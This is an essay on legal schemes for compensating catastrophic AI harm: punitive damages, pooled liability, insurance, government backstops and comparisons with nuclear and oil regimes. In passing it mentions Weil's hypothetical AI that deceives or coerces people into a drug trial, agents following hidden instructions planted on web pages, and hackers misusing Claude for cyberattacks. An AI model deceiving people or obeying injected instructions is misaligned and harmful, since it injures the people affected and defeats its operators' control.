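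Trout's better argument is that very high premiums could stop developers from doing work whose benefits they cannot charge for. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Gabriel Weil replied to a similar argument that grants or prizes are a better way to support such work. He also rejects the nuclear model for AI, arguing that engineers know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He concludes that developers and their insurers should carry the risk of the worst accidents.

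Trout's answer to such criticism, written in 2024, is that a developer's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap well above those assets takes nothing away from victims. By late 2026 Anthropic alone had well over $100 billion on hand, and investors valued it at around $2 trillion. A disaster would destroy much of that value, but the richest developers might now be able to pay $200 billion or more. By Trout's reasoning, the cap should therefore be higher.

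### Weil's damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil opposes any cap on developers' liability. He starts from the view that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large to compensate. Because a court cannot collect damages after such a catastrophe, he would make the developer pay earlier, when a smaller accident shows that it was running the risk.

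Under his scheme, a developer is strictly liable for the harm it causes. Before deploying a model, it must also carry insurance that increases with the model's dangerous capabilities, or have enough capital to cover itself. If an accident suggests that something far worse could have happened, victims receive compensation plus *punitive damages*, which courts normally use to punish malicious or reckless behaviour.

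Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court finds that deploying the system also created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk was $2 billion. Divided among the participants, this gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages as well as $100,000 in compensation.

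Not every accident says the same about the risk of catastrophe, so Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each victim's punitive damages, S:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

- N is the expected harm that no court could make the developer pay for ($2 billion in the example).
- CP is the victim's ordinary compensation ($100,000).
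- CT is the total expected harm that the developer could pay for ($10 million).
- EP measures how far preventing this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.
- EA is the average of that measure across all the harms the developer could pay for.

If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. In the example, EP equals EA, so the last fraction is 1 and each victim receives $20 million. If EP were half of EA, each would receive $10 million. Under the formula, developers therefore gain most from fixing the faults that could lead to disaster.

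Weil defines CT as expected harm but suggests that courts could estimate it from the harm the system actually did, which can make punitive damages too low. Suppose the harm at issue in the trial had only a one in ten chance of occurring when the developer released the system. If punitive damages are $2 billion when it does occur, the developer's expected payment is only $200 million, a tenth of the risk it created. Using the expected harm of $1 million for CT fixes this but raises the punitive damages to $20 billion for an accident that did $10 million of damage.

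Courts would also need to decide which harms are too large to compensate. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil said he understood that insurance policies stopped at about $10 billion, and that he would start with a low threshold. If a developer could show it had $100 billion of cover, the threshold would rise to that amount, and only larger potential losses would count towards N.

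### Trout's four criticisms

Trout makes four criticisms of Weil's scheme. Weil has answers to most of them, although he gave these answers to other people, some before Trout wrote.

The first criticism is that nobody has used punitive damages this way before, and that doing so would change all of accident law and might violate the constitutional right to due process, which limits such awards. Weil largely accepts this. The award in his example is 200 times the compensation, and he says courts have been reluctant to allow high multiples. He doubts that judges will drop the requirement of malice or recklessness on their own. But a legislature could drop it for AI alone, and a clear law would give developers the warning that due process requires. Weil was still promoting the scheme in February 2026, when Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk on it.

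Trout also thinks it may be hard to find small accidents that are related to catastrophic risks. Weil agrees that the scheme fails if developers can be confident of avoiding such accidents, but points out that developers need only expect a few, since the prospect of paying makes them careful. The Hugging Face attack suggests that such accidents happen, because better control of the agents might also have reduced the risk of something worse. It is much weaker evidence about whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

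Weil acknowledges in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that developers might also learn to prevent the warning accidents without making catastrophes much less likely. This is why he thinks the formula should give so much weight to EP.

Trout's third objection is that courts would produce erratic estimates and miss much of the available information. In Weil's example, a jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02% would award $200 million, and one that put it at 2% would award $20 billion. Weil replies that every policy on AI risk relies on some such estimate, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. Experts could test how likely the system was to be capable of each type of catastrophe and, if it was capable, how likely it was to cause one. The jury would then have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer would have seen it before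 the accident.

Weil adds that individual jury awards can be inaccurate as long as they are right on average. The errors average out only if the developer can pay the largest awards. If half of all juries award nothing and half award twice the correct amount, a developer that can't pay the higher amount in full will pay too little on average.

Finally, Trout argues that such uncertain damages would give developers little guidance on what to fix, and that developers might see lawyers as a safer investment than safety work. Weil's best answer is his insurance requirement, because an insurer would examine a model before deployment and charge more for dangerous ones. But this does not address the incentive to spend on lawyers. A developer facing a $2 billion award could easily justify spending $100 million to fight it, and much of the case would depend on a probability that nobody can check.

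### Friedman's shared liability

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman, then a law student at the University of Pennsylvania, proposes that when one frontier developer causes a catastrophe and cannot cover the full cost, all the others should pay the rest. He models this on American state guaranty associations, which pay policyholders when an insurer fails and collect the money from the remaining insurers.

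Each developer's share would depend on how risky it is. Friedman suggests estimating that risk from factors such as the developer's computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, a shorter account by Friedman, compares this method with the formulas the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation uses to charge banks for insuring their deposits. Developers could still buy ordinary insurance, which would raise the point at which their rivals have to pay.

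Sharing losses creates a moral hazard, since a developer might take more risks if its rivals would pay for the damage. Friedman's main answer is an *exhaustion threshold*, under which rivals pay nothing until the responsible developer has run out of money. This largely solves the problem, because a developer that would lose everything either way has no more reason to be reckless than it has today, when victims bear the losses it can't pay. Rivals are also better placed than victims to notice the risk and put pressure on the developer.

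Friedman is not sure that the law should always let the developer fail. The developer might be close to an important safety breakthrough, or a less careful company might buy its assets. He considers other triggers for the rivals' payments, including a fixed sum, a percentage of what the developer could pay, or a public authority's decision. Any of these brings back moral hazard. To limit it, the rivals' payments could be loans that the responsible developer has to repay, and the government could deny that developer grants and legal protections.

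The formula for dividing the cost is a bigger weakness. Computing power and revenue reflect a developer's size more than how careful it is, so a large developer with excellent safeguards could owe more than a small reckless one. The old nuclear indemnity fees had the same flaw. Friedman's scheme would need some measure of safety to avoid it.

Friedman hopes that developers would monitor one another, share safety tools and agree on common standards. Agreements between competitors can break antitrust law. He thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt. The exemption would have to be narrow, because an agreement to test models for longer could become an agreement to keep out new competitors. He points out that large American law firms have formed mutuals to insure one another even though they compete for clients. But a proper inspection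 of an AI developer might reveal valuable secrets that would help rivals copy its product, a risk law firms don't face when they assess one another's malpractice records.

### What one bankruptcy would do to the others

Suppose an accident causes $300 billion of damage and the responsible developer can pay only $100 billion. Four rivals have to find the remaining $200 billion:

| Developer | Share | Owes | Can pay |
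|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $80 billion | $120 billion |
| B | 30% | $60 billion | $70 billion |
| C | 20% | $40 billion | $30 billion |
| D | 10% | $20 billion | $25 billion |

Developer C goes bankrupt and leaves a shortfall of $10 billion. If A, B and D have to cover it in the same proportions, victims are paid in full, but B has only $6.25 billion left and D has $3.75 billion.

The accident would probably harm the rivals' finances too, which the example does not account for. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophic AI failure could set off a stock market crash and make it harder for companies to borrow. They report that leading AI-related companies have accounted for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, since ChatGPT's launch. If each rival in the example lost a quarter of its available money, the four could pay only $183.75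 billion. All of them would go bankrupt, and victims would still be owed $16.25 billion.

A limit on yearly payments, like the one for American reactor owners, would make this less likely, but victims would have to wait for compensation or the state would have to lend the money. The law would also need to decide whether the bankrupt developer's money goes first to victims or to its suppliers. If suppliers with huge computing contracts took most of it, rival developers would have to pay victims more.

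Even without further bankruptcies, sharing liability has limits. Weil points out that joint liability among several companies would increase the largest loss they could cover by less than a factor of ten. That would greatly help victims of a $300 billion accident, but not those of a catastrophe costing many trillions.

### An indemnity priced by experts

Trout's other 2024 paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the government cover disasters too large for private companies to insure. Any developer that trains a model with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to join a government indemnity programme and pay a fee for each training run. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, an article in the Georgia State University Law Review, also proposes a public scheme based on nuclear law, with particular attention to uses such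 as health care and self-driving cars.

To set Trout's fee, a government agency estimates how much each type of disaster would cost, and experts, including the developers, estimate how likely it is. If a training run of a certain size has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the fee is $1 billion. If the experts later reduce their estimate to 1 in 2,000, the fee falls to $500 million.

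The experts need a reason to answer honestly, but nobody can check their answers against a disaster that has not happened. Trout would use the *Bayesian Truth Serum*, a method the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than the experts predicted.

Suppose a survey asks 100 experts whether the chance of a certain disaster is high or low. The main part of each expert's score is the natural logarithm of the actual share divided by the predicted share:

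| Answer | Average prediction | Actual share | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 25% | 40% | 1.60 | +0.47 |
| Low | 75% | 60% | 0.80 | –0.22 |

"High" wins even though most experts chose "low". This scoring method encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high will usually expect more people to share that view than the average respondent predicts, so she expects "high" to score well if most others answer honestly. Experts also earn more for accurately predicting others' answers.

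A developer has a strong reason to understate the risk, because a lower estimate could save it hundreds of millions of dollars. Trout suggests making the rewards for honesty very large, or ignoring a developer's answer when calculating its own fee. But the second idea would give developers a reason to exaggerate the risk, because their answers would affect only their rivals' fees. Trout's better defence is to make sure most respondents are independent experts. He would also fine developers for collusion and ban them from surveying the experts beforehand.

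The method encourages experts to be honest, but with so little experience of AI disasters, they might all make the same mistake, and no scoring rule would reveal it. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. He argues that it would still be cheaper than having officials inspect every developer, and would use more of what developers know without making them reveal secrets.

Weil had already objected to taxing AI risk in advance. He told Filan that a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but that two AI models of the same size can pose very different risks. Trout wants the fee to depend on computing power, so the objection applies to his proposal unless the experts also judge each developer's safeguards. If they do not, a developer that improves its safety gets a lower fee only once the experts judge the whole industry to be safer.

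Trout would spend the fees on safety research, partly to help developers reduce the risks they are paying for. The government would add more money to projects that several developers support. The usual formula, called *quadratic funding*, adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the result to get the project's total funding. If four developers give $1 million each, the project receives $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If one developer gives all $4 million, the government adds nothing. This favours research that helps the whole industry, but developers could cheat by secretly funding one another's projects.

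### A mutual, catastrophe bonds and a backstop

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the 2026 report by Trout and colleagues, combines several of these ideas in layers but gives no amounts for them. Under its plan, ordinary insurers would cover part of the losses from a catastrophe but aren't expected to supply most of the money.

Much of it could come from a mutual of frontier developers, which would also fund shared safety research. Unlike Friedman's scheme, the mutual would have some money ready before an accident. It could also set conditions for membership, and the threat of exclusion would be powerful if the law required developers to have insurance. The weakness is that the mutual would have to enforce its rules on the handful of developers that own it. Trout and colleagues say it must be independent enough of each member to act as a real check, and they propose that it work with traditional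 insurers.

Investors could provide another layer through *catastrophe bonds*. Suppose they put $1 billion into a trust and receive a high rate of interest. If a specified AI disaster happens, the money pays claims and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get it back when the bond ends. Victims don't have to worry whether the investors can pay, because the money is already in the trust.

Holding the full payout in a trust also makes the bonds expensive. An insurer can use the same reserves to back many unrelated policies, but $100 billion of these bonds would need $100 billion in a trust. The bonds make up only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber insurance market. Some people hope bond prices would reveal how dangerous investors think AI is. Trout and colleagues doubt this would work well, because developers know much more about the risk than investors do. Somebody would still have to inspect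 the models before investors could set a sensible price.

The state would pay for losses above these private layers. The report cites Price-Anderson as a precedent. Under that law, Congress has promised only to consider what to do if the nuclear industry's money runs out, though the report describes this third tier as covered by the government. A real backstop for AI would have to commit public money in advance. In return, the government could demand better security and more openness from developers, and charge them premiums. It could also give insurers summary scores from classified tests of whether a model can help with cyberattacks or weapons.

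### Does a backstop subsidise the risk?

Trout and colleagues themselves call the American terrorism insurance programme a "straight subsidy" and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard. An AI backstop could easily do the same. Suppose a $1 trillion disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, with private sources paying the first $100 billion and the government paying the other $900 billion. The government's expected payout is $900 million a year, and if it charges nothing for this cover, the industry receives a subsidy of that size.

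A precaution that halved the risk would save the private layers $50 million a year and the government $450 million. If the government charges nothing, developers have a financial reason to spend only up to $50 million a year on it. Adding a public fee that falls with the risk would raise that limit to $500 million.

The best reply to the objection that a government backstop subsidizes AI developers is that taxpayers would probably have to help after a disaster anyway, so the subsidy already exists. A backstop at least lets the government charge developers for that support. It also need not weaken a developer's safety incentives if it covers only losses beyond what the developer and the private layers of coverage could have paid.

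But governments find it easier to promise to cover losses than to charge for that promise, as the terrorism programme shows. Trout and colleagues note that Price-Anderson has earned the government a modest profit, but this doesn't show that the price was right, since no disaster has tested it. A free backstop would also make investment in AI look safer than it is, and so encourage developers to expand faster. The case for a backstop therefore depends on the fee, and particularly on whether it falls when a developer becomes safer.

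### What no scheme can compensate

Some harms would leave victims without a legal claim under any of these rules. Weil gives political disinformation as an example. He also imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead, and OpenAI's next model causes an accident. Meta's decision contributed to the harm, but no court would hold Meta liable. Victims could also struggle to collect from a foreign developer. If the American government took over the industry, they could struggle to collect from it too, because a government can usually be sued only if it consents.

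Other losses are too large for the state to compensate in full. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so a million deaths would cost $10 trillion, about a third of annual American output. The state could pay victims' families something, but it would have to raise the money from an economy damaged by the same disaster. Friedman cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.

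If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Trout accepts that governments, too, are judgment-proof against such a risk. A fee for each training run, or damages after a near miss, could still give developers a reason to avoid extinction, because they would pay before it happened. Weil's scheme could do this only if courts put a value on the lives at risk. In almost every American state, the law compensates relatives for a death but not the dead person for losing their life. If courts applied that rule literally, damages for a quick and painless extinction would be zero, so Weil wants legislatures to change it.

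## One AI disaster under each regime, and where the comparison fails

The earlier cases divided losses in very different ways, and the result often differed from what the law had promised:

| Case | First payer | Industry layer | State's role | Cap | Who bore the residual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhopal | Union Carbide, $470 million | None | Settled on the victims' behalf | None in law, but the settlement was final | Victims and the Indian state |
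| American reactors | Plant's insurers, $0.5 billion | Reactor owners, $15.8 billion | Congress would consider further help | $16.3 billion | Nobody yet |
| Fukushima | TEPCO, after 120 billion yen from the state | Other utilities, under rules written afterwards | Lender and majority owner | None | Other utilities, electricity customers and taxpayers |
| *Prestige* | Owner's insurer, €22.8 million | Oil receivers, €148.7 million | Paid claimants in Spain | €171.5 million | Mostly the Spanish state |
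| Deepwater Horizon | BP, about $65 billion | Trust fund financed by an oil tax | Pressed BP to pay | $75 million for some damages, which BP waived | Little remained |
| Cosmos 954 | Soviet Union, C$3 million | None | Itself liable | None | Canada, which bore 79% of its costs |
| American launches | Launch company's insurer | None | About $4 billion, if Congress votes it | None | Nobody yet |
| Terrorism insurance | Commercial insurers | Surcharge on policyholders | 80% of losses above deductibles | $100 billion of insured losses a year | Nobody yet |
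| Childhood vaccines | Trust fund | Tax on each dose | Runs the fund | $250,000 for a death, or for pain and suffering | People with larger losses or failed claims |
| COVID-19 vaccines | Federal programme | None | Pays and decides claims | Manufacturers are immune | People whose claims the programme refused |

Only Fukushima and Deepwater Horizon cost tens of billions of dollars, and no pool set up in advance paid for most of either. BP was rich enough to pay for Deepwater Horizon, and the Japanese state kept TEPCO solvent so that it could pay for Fukushima. The upper layers of the American nuclear, launch and terrorism regimes have never paid anything, so there is no record of how they would work after a very large loss.

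### A $100 billion loss under six sets of rules

Suppose a developer's model causes $100 billion of damage in the United States. The developer can pay $30 billion from its own assets and holds another $0.5 billion of insurance. It has four rivals, each of which can also pay $30 billion. The calculation needs several more assumptions:

- Victims can prove that the developer is liable for all the damage, and they collect from it before its suppliers do.
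- The nuclear, oil and launch rules keep their present dollar amounts. Each developer counts as one reactor, and the faulty model counts as one tanker of the largest size.
- Under the oil rules, businesses that buy AI services replace the companies that receive oil. The highest treaty ceiling applies, and the developer keeps its liability cap.
- Under the launch rules, the developer's insurance meets the legal requirement and Congress votes the full $4 billion.
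- Under the terrorism rules, the programme accepts AI accidents. Victims' own insurance covers $40 billion of the damage, and the deductibles on it total $15 billion. The developer pays uninsured victims before it reimburses any insurer.
- Under shared residual liability, the rivals pay only after the developer has run out of money. They pay equal shares because they are equally risky.

| Rules (amounts in $ billion) | Developer's own assets | Insurers | Other firms | Federal government | Left for Congress or victims |
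|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tort law | 30 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 69.5 |
| Copy of Price-Anderson | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0 | 98.67 |
| Oil-style fund | 0 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0 | 98.98 |
| US launch rules | 30 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 65.5 |
| Terrorism-style reinsurance | 30 | 20.5 | 0 | 20 | 29.5 |
| Shared residual liability | 30 | 0.5 | 69.5 | 0 | 0 |

Applying Price-Anderson unchanged to an AI disaster leaves victims with $29 billion less than ordinary tort law would. It excuses the developer from almost everything it could have paid, and five contributions of $166 million replace that with only $0.83 billion. The oil rules fail for the same reason.

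A fairer comparison keeps the nuclear rules but changes the amounts. If each developer owed $19.9 billion, the nuclear rules would cover the whole loss. Shared residual liability also covers it but charges each rival only $17.4 billion, because the responsible developer first spends everything it has. The enlarged nuclear pool would leave that developer with $10.1 billion and cost its rivals that much more in total. Victims would also wait almost seven years for full payment if the limit on yearly payments grew in proportion.

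An enlarged oil-style fund would collect from customers instead. Suppose the developer pays its $30.5 billion and the industry sells $200 billion of AI services a year. A levy of about 3.5% on those sales would raise the other $69.5 billion in ten years, although somebody would have to lend the money in the meantime. The levy is less likely than a $17.4 billion bill to bankrupt anyone, but it gives rival developers much less reason to watch one another.

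Terrorism-style reinsurance does well here mainly because $40 billion of the damage is insured. American property and liability insurers have about $1.1 trillion of surplus capital, according to Trout, so they could afford their share. But he says existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. If the model had shut down the power grid, there might be almost no insured damage for the Treasury to share, leaving victims with the same $69.5 billion shortfall as under ordinary tort law.

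The order of payment also affects how much uninsured victims lose. If insurers and the Treasury could claim against the developer on equal terms with them, these victims would lose $41.7 billion instead of $29.5 billion. Taxpayers would eventually lose nothing, because the Treasury would recover 140% of its $20 billion through surcharges on commercial policies.

Shared residual liability is the only scheme in the table that pays victims in full, but it relies on rivals staying solvent. The rivals could still pay if the disaster destroyed up to 42% of their available money. If it destroyed half, all five developers would go bankrupt and victims would be $9.5 billion short.

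The scheme also depends on a court holding the first developer liable. Friedman acknowledges that rivals would have little to fear if courts rarely did so. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair. Such a ruling would also reduce what the developer pays under ordinary tort law and the launch rules.

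### Differences that only change the amounts

The American nuclear pool has 95 members, while the AI pool in the example has five. Each AI firm must therefore contribute more, but the industry can still share the loss. The smaller pool changes who pays only if a firm cannot cover its full contribution, since other firms, the state or the victims must then bear the rest.

AI developers also differ from one another far more than reactors do. Using mid-2025 figures, Trout found that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive a $20 billion liability. He thought it would probably bankrupt smaller start-ups such as Mistral, which investors valued at about $6 billion, and he was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. By late 2026, Anthropic could easily have paid that much. Equal contributions would therefore make little sense, and a fixed dollar amount could be out of date within a year.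 A formula like Friedman's could adjust for differences between developers and for changes over time.

Uncertainty about the size of the risk mostly affects prices. Trout reviewed how insurers had priced several kinds of catastrophe and concluded that they price a risk fairly well once they know it exists, even with little data. Insurers did badly with terrorism before 2001 and with business closures in the COVID-19 pandemic, which they had barely considered. AI disasters are now a recognised danger, which is encouraging, but a model could still cause a kind of disaster that nobody has thought of.

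### Differences that change who pays

Unlike a reactor accident, an AI disaster may have neither a known location nor an operator. Trout and colleagues note that an agent can follow hidden instructions on a web page that later changes or disappears, so the evidence may lie outside the developer's records. If agents from several companies set off failures in one another, there may be no single company clearly at fault. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved.

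In the worked example, every regime except terrorism-style reinsurance needs someone to identify the developer before most of the money can be paid. Under that regime, an insured business can claim on its own policy without knowing whose model failed. A no-fault fund like the one for childhood vaccines could also compensate people without insurance before the developer is identified, but its officials would still have to decide which harms AI had caused. Tran expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident".

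Harm that appears slowly is harder to compensate. People exposed to asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s often sued decades later, when some of the responsible companies no longer existed. A retrospective pool has a similar problem, since its members may have changed by the time it has to pay.

The chain of companies behind an AI product makes it harder to channel liability to one of them. A reactor's operator controls the plant and usually has substantial assets, but a business that deploys an AI model may be a start-up that cannot inspect the model. Tran thinks that choosing which company should be liable may border on the "practically infeasible". That seems too pessimistic for frontier models, since a legislature could name the developer, as Trout proposes. But the developer would then pay even when a customer used the model carelessly.

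The alternative is to keep several firms liable. The Future of Life Institute (2026) complains that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses. Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill, would let victims collect the full amount from any responsible firm in the chain, much as Senator Blackburn's draft would. If a careless deployer with $5 billion had contributed to the $100 billion disaster, victims would be left with $64.5 billion of losses instead of $69.5 billion. Under exclusive channelling, they could not sue the deployer.

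Openly released models leave fewer parties to pay. Anyone can download and adapt certain versions of Meta's Llama, and a developer cannot withdraw copies that others already hold. An oil-style levy on sales would raise nothing from people who run such a model on their own computers. A pool could still charge a rich developer like Meta, but another open model's developer might have only $1 billion. Under shared residual liability, its rivals would then pay the remaining $99 billion for a model they never sold, with users they could not monitor. A fee or insurance requirement before release, as for a rocket launch, would at least secure some money while the developer still controls the model.

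Deliberate misuse raises a different question about fairness. Tran reports that the nuclear conventions keep the operator liable even after a terrorist attack, on the theory that it is best placed to protect the plant. An AI developer can build safeguards into its model, but it cannot guard every computer where someone might misuse it. In November 2025, Anthropic reportedly caught Chinese state-backed hackers using its Claude model against dozens of targets, with the model doing 80–90% of the tactical work. The hackers would be unlikely to pay for the damage, and victims' insurers might refuse to cover such an attack by classifying it as an act of war.

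American law does not settle whether the developer should pay instead. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect US states to disagree, as they do over whether gun manufacturers must pay for mass shootings. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) proposes that developers be immune from claims over customers' misuse if they are certified by private bodies that the government supervises. If a customer had caused the $100 billion disaster, certification would save the developer $30 billion and leave victims to bear that loss too, unless the state paid. Misuse therefore resembles terrorism more than it resembles a reactor accident, and the state is a more natural payer for it. Insurance can also make some crimes worse. Scholars cited by Trout found that covering ransom payments makes ransomware more profitable.

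Someone would also have to pay for harm abroad. Suppose half of the $100 billion of damage occurred in other countries. Foreign victims could sue the developer, but no treaty obliges its government to pay them, and a national pool might exclude them. Under rules copied from the space treaties, the United States would owe the full $50 billion. Under rules copied from the nuclear conventions, countries would have to agree on how much each contributes. Tran recalls that countries with few or no reactors questioned why they should pay for larger and riskier programmes elsewhere, and governments without frontier developers could raise the same objection.

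The no-fault compensation model that international bodies, including the World Health Organization, used for vaccine injuries during the pandemic requires less agreement on whose law applies. It covered people even in conflict zones and countries with weak courts. But governments shared an urgent interest in distributing vaccines, whereas the United States and China compete over AI. Tran expects that rivalry to make a compensation treaty hard to negotiate.

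The state may also be a deployer of AI, not only an insurer. Tran argues that public money is harder to justify for AI than for vaccines, because private firms drive AI development for profit and its benefits are not clearly a public good. She makes an exception where a government is deeply involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. If an army's use of a model caused the disaster, the state could reasonably pay as the deployer.

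A government that buys and promotes AI also has a reason to keep developers' costs low. The American government promoted nuclear power while it capped the industry's liability, and India held shares in the company that ran the Bhopal plant. Such a government might charge too little for its backstop or settle claims cheaply. An independent body could set the fee, but the legislature would still have to approve the money for victims.

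### The dispute over the nuclear comparison

Trout defends the comparison mainly by arguing that advanced AI poses risks as large and uncertain as nuclear power did at the start. In his 2024 paper on the nuclear precedent, he also expects a pool of insurers to inspect developers much as nuclear insurers inspect reactors. In *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues also defend the comparison with civil nuclear power, and reply that one objection to it is really about nuclear weapons. But they acknowledge that secrecy at many AI companies makes it hard to verify safety claims or establish who is liable.

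Weil objects to the nuclear model on the grounds that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. This is a strong argument against a low liability cap, since a cap weakens the incentive to hold off on work that cannot yet be done safely. But it does not rule out sharing the loss among developers, because a pool that pays only after the responsible developer is bankrupt needs no cap on what that developer owes.

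Tran's objections do more damage to the case for copying the nuclear rules because they concern who pays. She does not reject the comparison outright, and expects AI to need a combination of strict liability, pooled compensation and channelling. Others doubt that AI needs a special regime based on one industry. Ramakrishnan defends ordinary negligence, with qualifications, for the models on which most AI products run, arguing that it is the most general and flexible claim in American accident law. That flexibility helps when a court has to sort out the roles of a developer, a deployer and a criminal, but it would not provide the missing $69.5 billion.

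The nuclear comparison is strongest for accidents during a developer's own testing or internal use. In the Hugging Face attack, one company built and ran the agents, no customer misused them, and investigators could trace the agents' actions. A pool of developers could cover a larger accident of this kind under rules much like those for reactors, provided each member owed billions of dollars instead of $166 million. The same pool would be a poor fit for an openly released model that a foreign government used as a weapon.
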